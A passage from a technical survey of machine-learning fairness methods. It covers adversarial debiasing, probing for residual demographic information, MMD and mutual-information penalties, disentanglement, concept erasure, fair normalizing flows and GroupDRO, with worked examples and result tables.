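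The rule contains no projection, so with the gradients from the two-weight example, λ must exceed 2 for the encoder's step to make the adversary's task harder. Below that, the gradient for predicting the disease outweighs the reversed gradient from the adversary, and the representation becomes more informative about the group.

DANN's adversary does not receive the true label, so the method aims for marginal invariance as a route to demographic parity. If disease prevalence differs between groups, this also pushes the encoder to discard some information about the disease. Researchers disagree about whether removing all group information is desirable.

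### Class-conditional adversaries

In *Deep Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Adversarial Networks*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2018) changed DANN to compare only examples with the same label. Their method, usually called CDANN, has a separate adversary for each class. In a disease classifier, one adversary would learn to predict demographic group among ill patients and another among healthy patients. If neither adversary does better than chance, the representation has class-conditional invariance, which ensures equalized odds.

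Li and colleagues proved that the best adversary for C sources estimates the probability that a representation z came from source m as

P_m(z) / (P_1(z) + … + P_C(z))

This equals 1/C for every z (no better than guessing) only if all the distributions are identical. The result applies to the best possible adversary, and an adversary trained on few examples may be much worse. In the two-group example, the adversary for ill patients would have only 100 cases from group 2, and a deep network could memorise them.

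To reduce this problem, CDANN adds another adversary that learns from all classes at once. It weights each example by the size of its group divided by the product of the number of classes and the number of examples in that group with the same label. In the two-group example, ill patients get a weight of 1.67 in group 1 and 5 in group 2, while healthy patients get 0.71 and 0.56. Both groups then have a weighted prevalence of 50%, so the adversary cannot use the difference in prevalence to recover the group. Li and colleagues designed CDANN for the same purpose as DANN, to make a classifier work on data from a new source, and not as a fairness method.

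CFair, from Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, also uses one adversary for each true label, but adds a goal: equal overall accuracy. They proved that if a classifier satisfies equalized odds, its error rates in two groups differ by

(difference in prevalence) × |false positive rate − false negative rate|

In the earlier example, prevalence differs by 20 percentage points between the groups, the false positive rate is 10% and the false negative rate is 20%. Multiplying the difference in prevalence by the difference between the error rates gives two points, which matches the gap between the accuracies of 87% and 89%. CFair therefore trains the predictor to minimise the sum of the two error rates instead of the overall error rate, by giving more weight to examples of the rarer label. The difference between the two rates cannot exceed their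 sum, so a small sum keeps the difference small.

On the Adult data, the other methods tested left a gap of about 12 points between the sexes in overall error, while CFair nearly eliminated it at its highest adversary strength. Total error increased considerably, partly because CFair gives the quarter of people with high incomes as much total weight as everyone else combined. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending in which the two labels are about equally common, CFair lost less accuracy than the other adversarial methods.

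### LAFTR and new tasks

In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) considered the case where one organisation releases a representation and others train their own classifiers on it. The first organisation cannot control those classifiers, so the representation itself has to prevent unfair predictions. Their method, LAFTR, uses a single adversary, which receives the representation when the goal is demographic parity and also receives the true label when the goal is equalized odds.

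LAFTR's adversary learns to maximise the share of group 1 plus the share of group 2 that it identifies correctly, minus 1, so guessing scores zero. Each share is calculated within its group, so a small group counts as much as a large one. With an ordinary loss, an adversary could score well on unbalanced data by always naming the larger group.

Madras and colleagues proved that no classifier trained on the representation can have a demographic parity gap larger than the best adversary's score, which is the sum of its accuracies on the two groups minus 1. In the two-group example, the model classifies 31% of group 1 and 17% of group 2 as positive, a gap of 14 points. An adversary could copy the model, guessing group 1 for every positive and group 2 otherwise. It would be right for 31% of group 1 and 83% of group 2, so its score would be 0.31 + 0.83 − 1 = 0.14, the same as the gap. The best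 adversary does at least as well, so if its score is close to zero, no classifier trained on the representation can have a large gap. A similar argument works for equalized odds.

"Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations" (LAFTR) tested whether the benefit carried over to new tasks, using insurance and medical records from over 60,000 patients. The sensitive attribute was age, divided at 70. After the encoder was trained and frozen, ordinary classifiers were trained on its output to predict ten kinds of insurance claim that had played no part in the encoder's training. Bias was measured by the equalized-odds gap, which is the difference in false positive rates between the two age groups plus the difference in false negative rates. LAFTR had the smallest gap of the five methods on seven of the ten tasks. Averaged over the ten tasks, the gap was 0.16 with LAFTR and 0.26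 for classifiers trained directly on the records.

An adversary that received only predictions and true labels, as in the method of Zhang and colleagues, left an average gap of 0.25. Training with this adversary made one set of predictions fairer without making the representation suitable for other predictions. This is good evidence that applying an adversary to the representation can help on a new task, although all the tasks used patients from one dataset.

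A gain on one fairness measure does not guarantee a gain on another. *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (2018) reports that LAFTR had a demographic parity gap of 0.029 and an equalized-odds gap of 0.244 when trained for demographic parity. Training it for equalized odds instead changed these gaps to 0.125 and 0.074, respectively.

| Method | Adversary's input | Adversaries | Fairness measure |
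|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Score, plus the true label for equalized odds | One | Demographic parity, equalized odds or equal opportunity |
| DANN | Representation | One | Demographic parity |
| CDANN | Representation | One per class and one for all classes | Equalized odds |
| LAFTR | Representation, plus the true label for equalized odds | One | Demographic parity, equalized odds or equal opportunity |
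| CFair | Representation | One per class | Equalized odds and equal accuracy |

### Information that the adversary misses

All these guarantees depend on a strong adversary. Early work often treated an adversary's failure to predict the demographic attribute during training as proof that the information was gone. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) tested this assumption on Twitter messages.

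One study trained a recurrent network, which reads a message word by word, to predict either whether the message was positive or negative or whether it mentioned another user. An adversary with gradient reversal tried to recover the message author's race, gender or age from the network's representation. The race labels were estimated from location and wording, not reported by the message authors. Each task label had equal numbers of messages from each group, so guessing the attribute gave 50% accuracy, and knowing it did not help with the main task.

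After training, Elazar and Goldberg applied a probe with the same design as the adversary to the same messages. In the experiment on sentiment and race, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data, but the probe's was 56.0%, rising to 59.7% on messages the network had never processed. The probe was also more accurate than the adversary in the other experiments, where the adversary was again near 50%.

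| Main task and attribute | Probe accuracy, plain training | Probe accuracy, with adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary removed more than half of the recoverable information about race in the sentiment task, measured as probe accuracy above chance, but little of the information about gender. Elazar and Goldberg also deliberately linked race to sentiment by varying the proportions of the groups between positive and negative messages. Probe accuracy for race was then 73.5% with plain training and 60.6% with the adversary.

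One reason for the difference between adversary and probe is that the encoder changes throughout training. When the adversary learns to use one pattern in the representation, the encoder changes that pattern. The encoder needs to defeat only the current adversary, not every classifier that someone could train later. A probe trains on a fixed representation, so it can continue until it finds whatever patterns remain.

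The adversary's accuracy can also be misleading. If there are two groups and the adversary is wrong about every person, reversing its answers gives a perfect prediction. An encoder can therefore increase the adversary's error by swapping the patterns for the two groups, without removing any information.

Elazar and Goldberg also ruled out the explanation that the encoder and adversary had removed the attribute only from messages they had memorised. If they had, a probe trained on one part of the training data and tested on another should have scored about 50%, but it scored between 58.1% and 64.3%. They found some evidence that rare words were responsible. Messages whose authors' race the probes consistently identified contained rarer words than messages on which the probes disagreed. A rare word appears in few training steps, so the adversary has few chances to change how the network represents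 it.

### Stronger adversaries

An obvious remedy is a more powerful adversary. Ganin and colleagues had noted that their theory requires one at least as flexible as the label predictor. Elazar and Goldberg tried adversaries with up to 8,000 hidden units instead of 300, different values of λ, and several adversaries at once. In the balanced sentiment task, using five adversaries reduced probe accuracy for race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but larger single adversaries did not help. When race and sentiment were linked, larger adversaries left more information in the representation than the standard one did. No setting worked best for every task, and none removed the attribute completely.

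Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, changed what the encoder learns to do to the adversary. Their Adversarial Scrubber places a small extra network, the scrubber, after a BERT encoder, a language model that others had already trained on large amounts of text. Instead of making the adversary wrong, the encoder and scrubber learn to make it uncertain. They minimise

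L_c − λ₁H

where L_c is the error on the main task and H is the entropy of the adversary's output. With two groups, entropy is highest when the adversary gives each a probability of 50%. Swapping the patterns for the two groups therefore gains the encoder nothing, since a confident wrong answer has low entropy. For a dataset with three gender categories, they added a penalty on the probability that the adversary gave to the correct category. They found this penalty unsuitable for two categories because it led to exactly that kind of swap.

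They followed Elazar and Goldberg's advice and trained new probes after debiasing, on eight datasets of dialogue, tweets and biographies. They reported each probe's F1 score, which combines the share of its positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. To measure how hard the attribute was to extract, they also trained probes on growing portions of the data and calculated how much information someone would still need to reconstruct the group labels. A probe that needs many examples before it predicts well scores worse on this measure than one that learns quickly, even if both end with the same accuracy.

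On one set of tweets, the probes' F1 score for gender fell from 68.6 to 48.6 and their score for age, measured separately, fell from 59.0 to 50.5, where guessing gives 50. Performance on the main task hardly changed. On the race data that Elazar and Goldberg used, the probes' score for race fell from 81.7 to 58.2, while the score for sentiment fell from 76.9 to 72.9. The race labels also became harder to reconstruct. Even with the stronger method, the probes still recovered race better than chance.

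The two methods are hard to compare directly because BERT encodes more about race than the recurrent network does before debiasing. The Scrubber lowered probe accuracy on BERT by 23.0 points, from 31.2 to 8.2 points above chance. Five ordinary adversaries lowered it on the recurrent network by only 9.7 points, from 14.5 to 4.8, but the final figure was lower.

The later probes' scores also depended on where the probe was placed. On the race data, the F1 score was 58.2 after the scrubber but 69.7 at the encoder's output just before it, so reusing only the encoder would give a representation with much more information about race. The probes were small standard networks, and a more powerful one might recover more from either place. All of these results concern text. A low probe score also does not by itself mean that error rates are equal across groups.

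### Instability and adversary strength

Ordinary training minimizes a single loss. Adversarial training looks for a saddle point, where neither the predictor nor the adversary can improve its own objective by changing alone. They can keep undoing each other's changes without reaching that point. Zhang and colleagues called the method "touchy" because poor settings quickly made training diverge. Even with their small income model, their first attempts often ended closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. They got better results by increasing α with the square root of the number of training steps while shrinking the predictor's step size. Madras and colleagues also attributed some of LAFTR's uneven results to unstable training.

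High values of λ make the problem worse. The usual loss for a wrong group estimate has no upper limit, so an encoder can keep lowering its total loss by making the adversary more confidently wrong, even if the main task suffers. In Elazar and Goldberg's sentiment task, accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing, when λ was 5. With ten adversaries, the network could not learn the task at all. *Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS* (2020), a speech synthesis paper, states that unusual examples can also disrupt training by producing very large gradients, and describes capping the adversary's gradient as a remedy.

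Theory gives little help in choosing the adversary's strength, λ. Zhao and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 1,000 on the Adult data. The adversary's accuracy is a poor guide, so a developer has to train a new probe for each setting or compare fairness gaps on validation data. If the validation patients come from the training hospital, the developer will choose a strength that suits that hospital but may be too weak or too strong elsewhere.

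### The need for group labels

Every method in this section requires group labels, at least for the examples that train the adversary. CDANN and CFair also need enough examples of every combination of group and class, and the number of adversaries grows with the number of classes. A classifier for 27 skin conditions would need 27 adversaries, some with very few cases from a rare group. *Algorithmic Decision Making with Conditional Fairness* (2020) calls this approach impractical when groups must be compared within many categories.

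The trained model can often work without group labels, which is an advantage over setting a separate threshold for each group. But some designs still need the sensitive attribute for every new person. Zhang and colleagues' income model took sex as an input, and Madras and colleagues' encoder took the sensitive attribute along with the other data.

An adversary also targets only the attribute it learns to predict. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested this on tweets labelled for both age and gender. With plain training, probes predicted age with an F1 score of 66.5 and gender with 69.3. An adversary for age alone reduced these scores to 61.5 and 62.6, and an adversary for gender alone gave similar results. Using both adversaries reduced them to 53.8 and 54.4. A hospital that records sex but not race could train an adversary for sex, but it would have no direct way to remove information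 about race or to check how much remained.

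## Other ways to remove or separate demographic information in a network

An adversary can miss information that a later probe finds, and training against it is often unstable. Many other methods have the same goal but do not use an adversary. Some add a term to the training loss that measures the distance between the groups' representations. Others confine the sensitive attribute to a part of the representation that the classifier does not use, or edit the representation after training.

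### Matching distributions

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) estimates how different two distributions are from a sample of each. Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015), in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, use it to penalise differences between two groups' representations. For N₀ representations z from one group and N₁ representations z′ from the other, it equals

(1/N₀²) Σᵢⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ) + (1/N₁²) Σᵢⱼ k(z′ᵢ, z′ⱼ) − (2/(N₀N₁)) Σᵢⱼ k(zᵢ, z′ⱼ)

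The function k, called a kernel, measures how similar two representations are. A common choice is exp(−γ‖z − z′‖²), which is 1 for identical representations and approaches 0 as they move apart. The formula adds the average similarity within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity between the groups. With this kernel and enough data, the result is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

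Suppose each representation is a single number, with values of −1 and 1 in one group and 0 and 0 in the other. Both groups have a mean of 0, so a penalty on the difference in means would be zero. With γ = 1, the kernel gives an average similarity of 0.51 within the first group, 1 within the second and 0.37 between them. The MMD is therefore 0.77, which reflects the first group's wider spread.

Applying the penalty to all patients at once encourages marginal invariance, while calculating it separately for ill and healthy patients would encourage class-conditional invariance. Either way, each training batch must contain enough people from every group. In a batch of 100 images, a group that makes up 5% of the data contributes about five, which is too few to show a subtle difference.

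### The variational fair autoencoder

An autoencoder compresses an input into a short representation and then reconstructs the input from it. A variational autoencoder produces a normal distribution for each person and samples the representation from it. A penalty pulls all these distributions towards the same standard normal distribution, so storing information in the representation increases the penalty.

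Louizos and colleagues give the sensitive attribute to the decoder, the part that reconstructs the input. Storing a person's sex in the representation too would incur the penalty without improving the reconstruction. But if sex is correlated with the label, this can also remove information that the classifier needs. They therefore also train the representation to predict the label. This can bring back some information about sex, so they add the MMD penalty to remove it. The encoder takes the attribute as an input, so the method only works if each new person's group is known.

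"The Variational Fair Autoencoder" tested representations with two probes: logistic regression, which is linear, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees and can find nonlinear patterns. On the Adult income data, an older method called LFR had the smallest gap in positive predictions between groups, but the random forest could still recover the demographic attribute from its representation. The variational fair autoencoder removed more information about the attribute. On 147,473 health records, logistic regression could not recover the attribute from the autoencoder's representation, but the random forest did better than chance. The predictions on those records are little evidence about fairness, because only 15% of the patients went to hospital and every classifier appeared to predict that nobody would, which satisfies demographic parity whatever the representation contains.

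The method worked better on photographs of 38 people lit from five directions. Logistic regression identified the direction of the light with 96% accuracy from the original images and 57% from the representations, while accuracy at recognising the person rose from 78% to 85%. Removing information about lighting did not reduce accuracy because lighting is unrelated to identity, but demographic attributes are often correlated with the label, so removing information about them may reduce it.

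### Mutual-information penalties

Mutual information measures how much the representation Z reduces uncertainty about the group A:

I(A; Z) = H(A) − H(A | Z)

H is entropy, and H(A) is 1 bit when there are two equally common groups. If the representation always allows a calibrated guess of the group with 90% confidence, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. Mutual information of zero means that the representation and the group are independent.

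Calculating H(A | Z) requires the true probability of each group given the representation, which is unknown. *Learning Not to Learn* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2018) approximates this probability with a network that predicts the attribute. The encoder learns to make this network uncertain, as in the Adversarial Scrubber, and also trains against it through a gradient reversal layer. In practice, the method is a form of adversarial debiasing and has the same weakness. If the predictor fails to detect a pattern, the estimated mutual information is too low.

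Kim and colleagues tested the penalty on celebrity photographs with an extreme link between age and sex. One training set contained only women under 30 and men aged 40 or over, and the other contained the reverse. A network trained on the first set to recognise sex classified 59.9% of the second set correctly without the penalty and 68.0% with it. The gains were much larger on handwritten digits that the researchers had coloured so that each digit had its own typical colour. They suggest that removing colour is purely beneficial because it is unrelated to a digit's shape, whereas age and sex are not completely independent in faces.

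*Learning Unbiased Representations via Mutual Information Backpropagation* (2020) estimates the mutual information with a different kind of neural network. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) searches an ordinarily trained model for a less biased subnetwork. The search uses the mutual information between the model's predictions and those of a classifier that predicts the bias. The paper's argument holds only if this classifier is nearly perfect, which is one reason to keep updating the classifier during the search.

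### Giving the attribute a separate place

Disentanglement methods divide a representation into parts that hold different information. *Fairness by Learning Orthogonal Disentangled Representations* (Sarhan, Navab and colleagues, 2020) trains one part to predict the label and another to predict the sensitive attribute. As in a variational autoencoder, the network draws each part from a normal distribution, but penalties pull the two distributions towards centres at right angles to each other, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1). A further penalty makes predictions of the attribute from the label part as uncertain as possible.

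Sarhan and colleagues describe the right angle as a proxy for independence. This proxy is weak because two sets of numbers can have perpendicular averages and still vary together from person to person. The method therefore has to rely heavily on the uncertainty penalty. They report the best results to date on three of five datasets, but only two of the five concern demographic groups.

*Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (Creager, 2023) describes a more adjustable design, the Flexibly Fair VAE. It handles several attributes at once, and a user can modify the encoder's output afterwards to remove information about a chosen combination, such as sex and whether someone wears glasses.

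EnD, from Tartaglione, Barbano and Grangetto (2021), in *EnD*, keeps a single representation and changes the angles between people's representations instead. It adds two terms to the ordinary loss L:

L + αR⊥ + βR∥

R⊥ is the average absolute cosine similarity between the representations of people in the same group. The cosine is 1 if two representations point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, so minimising R⊥ stops members of a group from clustering together. R∥ is 1 minus the average similarity between the representations of people with the same label from different groups. Minimising it draws, for example, an ill woman's representation towards those of ill men.

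On digits with a coloured background, accuracy on test images where colour was not linked to the digit was 33.4% with plain training, 45.7% with R⊥ alone, 75.4% with R∥ alone and 83.7% with both. R∥ is more useful but works only if every label occurs in more than one group. Tartaglione and colleagues also trained on one set of Kim and colleagues' photographs and tested on the set with the opposite link.

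| Task and training set | Plain training | Mutual-information penalty | EnD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, trained on young women and older men | 59.9% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Sex, trained on older women and young men | 57.8% | 64.2% | 69.4% |
| Age, trained on young women and older men | 54.3% | 65.3% | 76.0% |
| Age, trained on older women and young men | 48.9% | 62.2% | 74.3% |

In the two age tasks, no man in the training set was in the same age range as any woman, so R∥ had no pairs to compare. EnD's gains there must have come from R⊥.

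One test of EnD used 898 chest X-rays from two Italian hospitals, with the hospital as the attribute to remove. Most of the patients from one hospital had COVID-19 and most from the other did not. A network trained without EnD detected 70.0% of cases at the first hospital and 52.1% at the second. With EnD, it detected 68.2% and 68.4%, and the false alarm rate at the first hospital fell from 40.7% to 23.7%. The test patients, about 135 from each hospital, came from the same two hospitals as the training patients, so the experiment shows that EnD can weaken a known shortcut but not that the network would work at a third hospital.

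### Fair contrastive learning

Supervised contrastive learning trains a network to place examples with the same label close together in its representation and examples with different labels far apart. If most of the ill patients in a dataset are men and most of the healthy ones are women, the network can achieve much of this by separating men from women.

Fair supervised contrastive learning (FSCL) pulls the representation of an ill man towards those of ill women and other ill men, but pushes it away only from those of healthy men. Encoding sex hinders the pull towards ill women and does not help separate ill men from healthy men, so the network has to use signs of the disease. Like EnD's R∥, the pull across groups requires examples of each label from more than one group.

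### FairSplit

FairSplit, published in October 2026, combines a separate place for the attribute with a kernel penalty. Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRSPLIT*, assign each number in the representation to either a Fair Space, which the classifier uses, or a Sensitive Space, which it does not. For the j-th number, they calculate

bⱼ = V(group) / (V(label) + V(group))

V(label) is how much the number varies among people with the same label, and V(group) is how much it varies among people in the same group. If these are 2 and 6, then bⱼ is 0.75, which means the number follows the label more closely than the group. Any number with a bⱼ above 0.5 goes in the Fair Space. Training recalculates bⱼ on every batch and smooths the results over time.

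Sorting does not remove sensitive information from the numbers that stay, so FairSplit also uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). Like MMD, HSIC relies on kernels, and with a suitable kernel it is zero only if two variables are independent. Training reduces the HSIC between the Fair Space and the attribute and increases it for the Sensitive Space. Shkabrii and colleagues prove that if the classifier's last layer is linear, the largest difference between groups' average scores is at most

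c · B · √(K · d) · √HSIC

where d is the number of dimensions in the Fair Space, K the number of classes, B the largest weight in the last layer, and c a constant that grows as the smallest group becomes rarer. The bound was twice the actual gap on the Adult data and 14 times the gap on COMPAS, where the smallest group was 5% of the data.

The table compares FairSplit with plain training. The parity gap is the largest demographic parity gap between any two groups on any prediction. Predictive performance is the F1 score for the age task and average precision for the other tasks. Average precision is higher when positive cases are ranked above negative ones.

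| Task and attribute | Parity gap, plain | Parity gap, FairSplit | Performance, plain | Performance, FairSplit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness in photographs, sex | 52.8 | 18.3 | 84.5 | 80.4 |
| High income (Adult), sex | 19.4 | 1.0 | 76.7 | 72.9 |
| Age group in photographs, race | 27.9 | 12.6 | 73.8 | 70.4 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS), sex and age | 35.2 | 16.8 | 69.1 | 66.8 |

The reductions are large, but the advantage over the best competing method is often small. On the attractiveness task, another method reached a parity gap of 20.4 points with similar average precision, and on the Adult data one reached 0.7. Most of the improvement comes from the HSIC penalty. Without dividing the representation, the penalty lowered the attractiveness gap to 26.6 points, which is about three-quarters of the full reduction.

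The loss in average precision depends on how strongly the label is linked to the group. When Shkabrii and colleagues resampled photographs to raise the difference between the sexes in how often people smiled from 5 to 45 percentage points, the loss rose from 0.9 to 6.7 points. The method also depends on correct group labels. With 30% of the labels missing, the attractiveness gap was 28.0 points, but with 30% wrong, the benefit disappeared.

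FairSplit also had some success on a new task. The researchers trained a Fair Space on features from CLIP, a large pretrained image model, to predict whether people had high cheekbones. They then froze it and trained a new linear layer to predict whether people were young. The parity gap between the sexes was 9.1 points, compared with 21.4 for the same procedure without FairSplit. Average precision was also lower, at 93.1 compared with 96.5. Both tasks used the same collection of celebrity photographs.

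### Linear concept erasure

Concept erasure can edit a network's representation after training. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to predict a demographic attribute, then removes the direction in the representation that the classifier uses. It repeats this until new linear classifiers do no better than guessing. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes a related method, RLACE, which replaces the repeated steps with an adversarial game between a linear predictor and a limited linear edit.

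*LEACE* (2023) gives a formula that needs no repetition. It makes the covariance between the attribute and every number in the representation zero, which for two groups means giving them the same average representation. If each person's group is known, the edit is

x′ = x − (average of the person's group) + (overall average)

The standard version learns its edit from people whose group is known and can then edit representations of people whose group is unknown. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that this version changes the representation as little as possible on average and, for a two-group attribute, removes at most one direction after rescaling the representation.

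Here is an example with two people in each group and two numbers per person.

| Person | Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (3, 1) | (2, 1) |
| 2 | A | (3, −1) | (2, −1) |
| 3 | B | (1, 3) | (2, 3) |
| 4 | B | (1, −3) | (2, −3) |

Before the edit, the first number is enough to identify each person's group. The group averages are (3, 0) and (1, 0) before the edit, and both are (2, 0) afterwards. Logistic regression trained on the edited numbers would give everyone a 50% chance of belonging to each group, because any weight on the second number that helped with person 3 would hurt equally with person 4. A nonlinear probe can still identify all four people's groups correctly by squaring the second number, which gives 1 for everyone in group A and 9 for everyone in group B.

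Even a linear classifier can treat the groups differently after the edit. For example, one that selects people whose second number exceeds 2 would select half of group B and nobody in group A. LEACE guarantees only that no linear predictor of the attribute has a lower average loss than a constant guess, for the usual convex losses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that some linear scores can still predict the attribute better than chance when measured by AUROC. If one group's values are all 0 and the other's are 1, 1, 1 and −3, both averages are 0, but ranking people by value gives an AUROC of 0.75.

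Erasure can also remove information about the label when the label and group are correlated. A variant called SPLINCE reduces this problem by preserving the covariance between the representation and the label.

### Fair normalizing flows

Every step of a normalizing flow is reversible, so anyone who knows the distribution of the network's inputs can calculate the exact distribution of its outputs. In 2021, Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev introduced fair normalizing flows, which use a separate flow for each group, trained to give both groups the same output distribution.

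Suppose a blood measurement is normally distributed with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in group A, and a mean of 14 and a standard deviation of 4 in group B. Subtracting each group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation gives both groups a standard normal distribution. An output of 1 could then come from a measurement of 12 in group A or 18 in group B, so the output carries no information about the group. But a measurement of 12 becomes 1 in group A and −0.5 in group B, so two people with the same measurement can get different outputs. Choosing which group's flow to apply also requires knowing each new person's group.

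The advantage of flows is that a developer can calculate a limit on how much demographic information remains. The limit comes from the best possible adversary's score, which the developer can calculate from the flows' two output distributions. LAFTR's limit on the parity gap also depends on the best possible adversary, but training may not find that adversary.

The limit is only as accurate as the estimated input distributions, which are much harder to estimate for images than for one blood measurement. It also applies only to the population those distributions describe. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) shows that nobody can guarantee that a representation is fair without access to the data distribution on which it will be used. A developer who estimates the distributions at one hospital therefore has no guarantee of fairness at another.

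### How much information remains

In *10 Years of Fair Representations*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) argue that many of these methods cannot remove information in the strict sense. Some networks pass each value through a function such as tanh, which turns 2 and 3 into 0.964 and 0.995. The results are closer together but still distinct, so a sufficiently precise probe can tell them apart. According to their theorem, every layer of a network with such functions and no randomness has the same mutual information with the attribute as the input does.

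The theorem holds only if the network's weights also keep different inputs distinct, an assumption the paper does not fully state. For example, a layer that multiplies the first number in the erasure example by zero destroys information, even if tanh follows it. The result also assumes unlimited numerical precision. Cerrato and colleagues note that rounding values coarsely or adding random noise avoids the problem, and so can the widely used ReLU function, which turns every negative value into zero.

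They tested eight methods on six tabular datasets about income, credit, marketing and reoffending. For each method, they varied the strength of the fairness penalty and built probes with automated machine learning, which searches many kinds of model and settings for the best probe. At high penalty strengths, probes performed close to chance on methods that use noise or coarse rounding, including the variational fair autoencoder. On methods that use neither, including gradient reversal, an MMD penalty and a flow designed to work without group labels for new people, probes still predicted the attribute well above chance at many or all strengths.

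The variational fair autoencoder also uses MMD, so the penalty alone does not explain the difference, although the methods differ in other ways. The theorem does not explain every failure either, since gradient reversal with ReLU also did not consistently remove the attribute. Despite these differences, the methods produced similarly fair decisions. Cerrato and colleagues suggest that a weak classifier can make roughly equal decisions across groups because it predicts the label poorly, even when its representation still reveals the group.

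Shkabrii and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026 on the numbers that each method's classifier used. They trained a linear probe and a small neural network to predict the attribute from these numbers, and measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy in each group. MMD appears only for the Adult data because that method handles only two groups and two labels.

| Data and probe | Guessing | Plain training | Adversary | MMD | FairSplit |
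|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, linear | 50% | 71.7% | 80.0% | 68.9% | 60.5% |
| Adult, neural | 50% | 79.1% | 80.1% | 79.3% | 78.5% |
| Age photographs, linear | 33% | 69.4% | 70.0% | – | 48.9% |
| Age photographs, neural | 33% | 68.2% | 66.4% | – | 60.6% |
| COMPAS, linear | 25% | 45.1% | 48.7% | – | 25.3% |
| COMPAS, neural | 25% | 48.5% | 47.8% | – | 35.2% |

On COMPAS with FairSplit, the neural probe did better than guessing, but the linear probe did not. On the Adult data, the neural probe recovered sex about equally well after every method, including plain training.

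On the attractiveness task, even a linear probe predicted sex more accurately from the Fair Space (88.2%) than from the whole representation of the network trained in the standard way (85.7%). FairSplit still reduced the parity gap by about two-thirds, so the classifier's decisions depended less on sex even though sex remained easy to predict from the features it used.

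## Training objectives that protect the worst-off group or penalise gaps

The methods above change what a network encodes about a person's group, in the hope of making its predictions fairer. A developer can instead build that goal into the training objective, either by minimising the loss on the worst-off group or by penalising differences between groups. The network's representation may still contain demographic information, which some of these methods use.

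### GroupDRO

Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) replaces the average loss with the largest group loss. It looks for the network f that makes

max over groups g of L_g(f)

as small as possible, where L_g is the average loss in group g. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave a practical way to train large networks like this. Training on only the worst group at each step can be unstable, so their algorithm keeps a weight q_g for every group and updates it gradually:

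q_g ← q_g · exp(η · L_g) / Σₕ qₕ · exp(η · Lₕ)

The network then takes an ordinary training step on the weighted loss.

Suppose two groups start with equal weights of 0.5, their losses are 0.2 and 0.6, and the step size η is 1. The exponentials of η times the losses are 1.22 and 1.82. Multiplying these by the old weights gives 0.61 and 0.91, and dividing by their sum gives new weights of 0.40 and 0.60. If the losses never changed, the second group's weight would reach 0.69 after two steps and 0.98 after ten. If the second group's loss fell below the first's, weight would start to shift back to the first group.

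Sagawa and colleagues usually defined a group as a combination of attribute and label. One of their tasks was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. The smallest group, blond men, had 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. The table shows test accuracy on all photographs and on the worst group.

| | Plain, all | Plain, worst group | GroupDRO, all | GroupDRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
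| Standard settings | 94.8% | 41.1% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 95.8% | 37.8% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 94.6% | 25.0% | 91.8% | 88.3% |

With standard settings, GroupDRO made no difference. The network classified almost every training image correctly, so the loss was close to zero in every group and the largest loss was as small as the average. The errors appeared only on new photographs. Byrd and Lipton found the same problem with fixed weights.

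An L2 penalty 1,000 times the usual strength prevented the network from fitting the training data perfectly, so the training objective determined which groups had more errors. Plain training classified 40.4% of the worst group's training images correctly, compared with 93.4% for GroupDRO. The penalty also brought training and test accuracy closer together, so most of that advantage carried over to new photographs. Early stopping works similarly, by ending training before the network has fitted all the training data.

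Small groups still tend to have a larger difference between training and test accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant, so the amount added for a group of 100 is three times that for a group of 900. This raised worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 87.8% on the celebrity photographs, and from 84.6% to 90.5% on a set of bird photographs whose smallest group had 56 training images.

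With both methods tuned, GroupDRO also did better than resampling the groups equally, reaching 88.9% accuracy against 83.3% on the worst group of celebrity photographs. GroupDRO needs group labels for the training data and for the validation data used to choose its settings, but the trained model doesn't need them to make predictions about new people.

If a group's loss stays high for a reason that training cannot fix, such as incorrect labels, its weight will keep growing anyway. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) reports that the weights can collapse onto a single hard group when the dataset is small and the weights change quickly. Only five of its lung-scan training cases were women with squamous cell carcinoma. The paper adds a penalty that pulls the weights back towards equality.

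### The choice of groups

GroupDRO can fail even with good settings if the developer picks the wrong groups. Alloula, Jones and colleagues tested this in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025), using chest X-rays, digits, faces and online comments. In the X-ray task, networks learned to detect fluid around the lungs. The researchers chose training data in which the presence of a pacemaker matched the diagnosis in 95% of patients of one sex and 80% of the other. In the test data, pacemakers and diagnoses were unrelated.

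A developer who noticed a gap between the sexes would probably use the sexes as the groups. But however training weights them, the presence or absence of a pacemaker still matches the diagnosis in 80% to 95% of the weighted data, so the shortcut still works. If the groups are defined by both pacemaker and diagnosis, training can give more weight to the patients for whom the shortcut fails.

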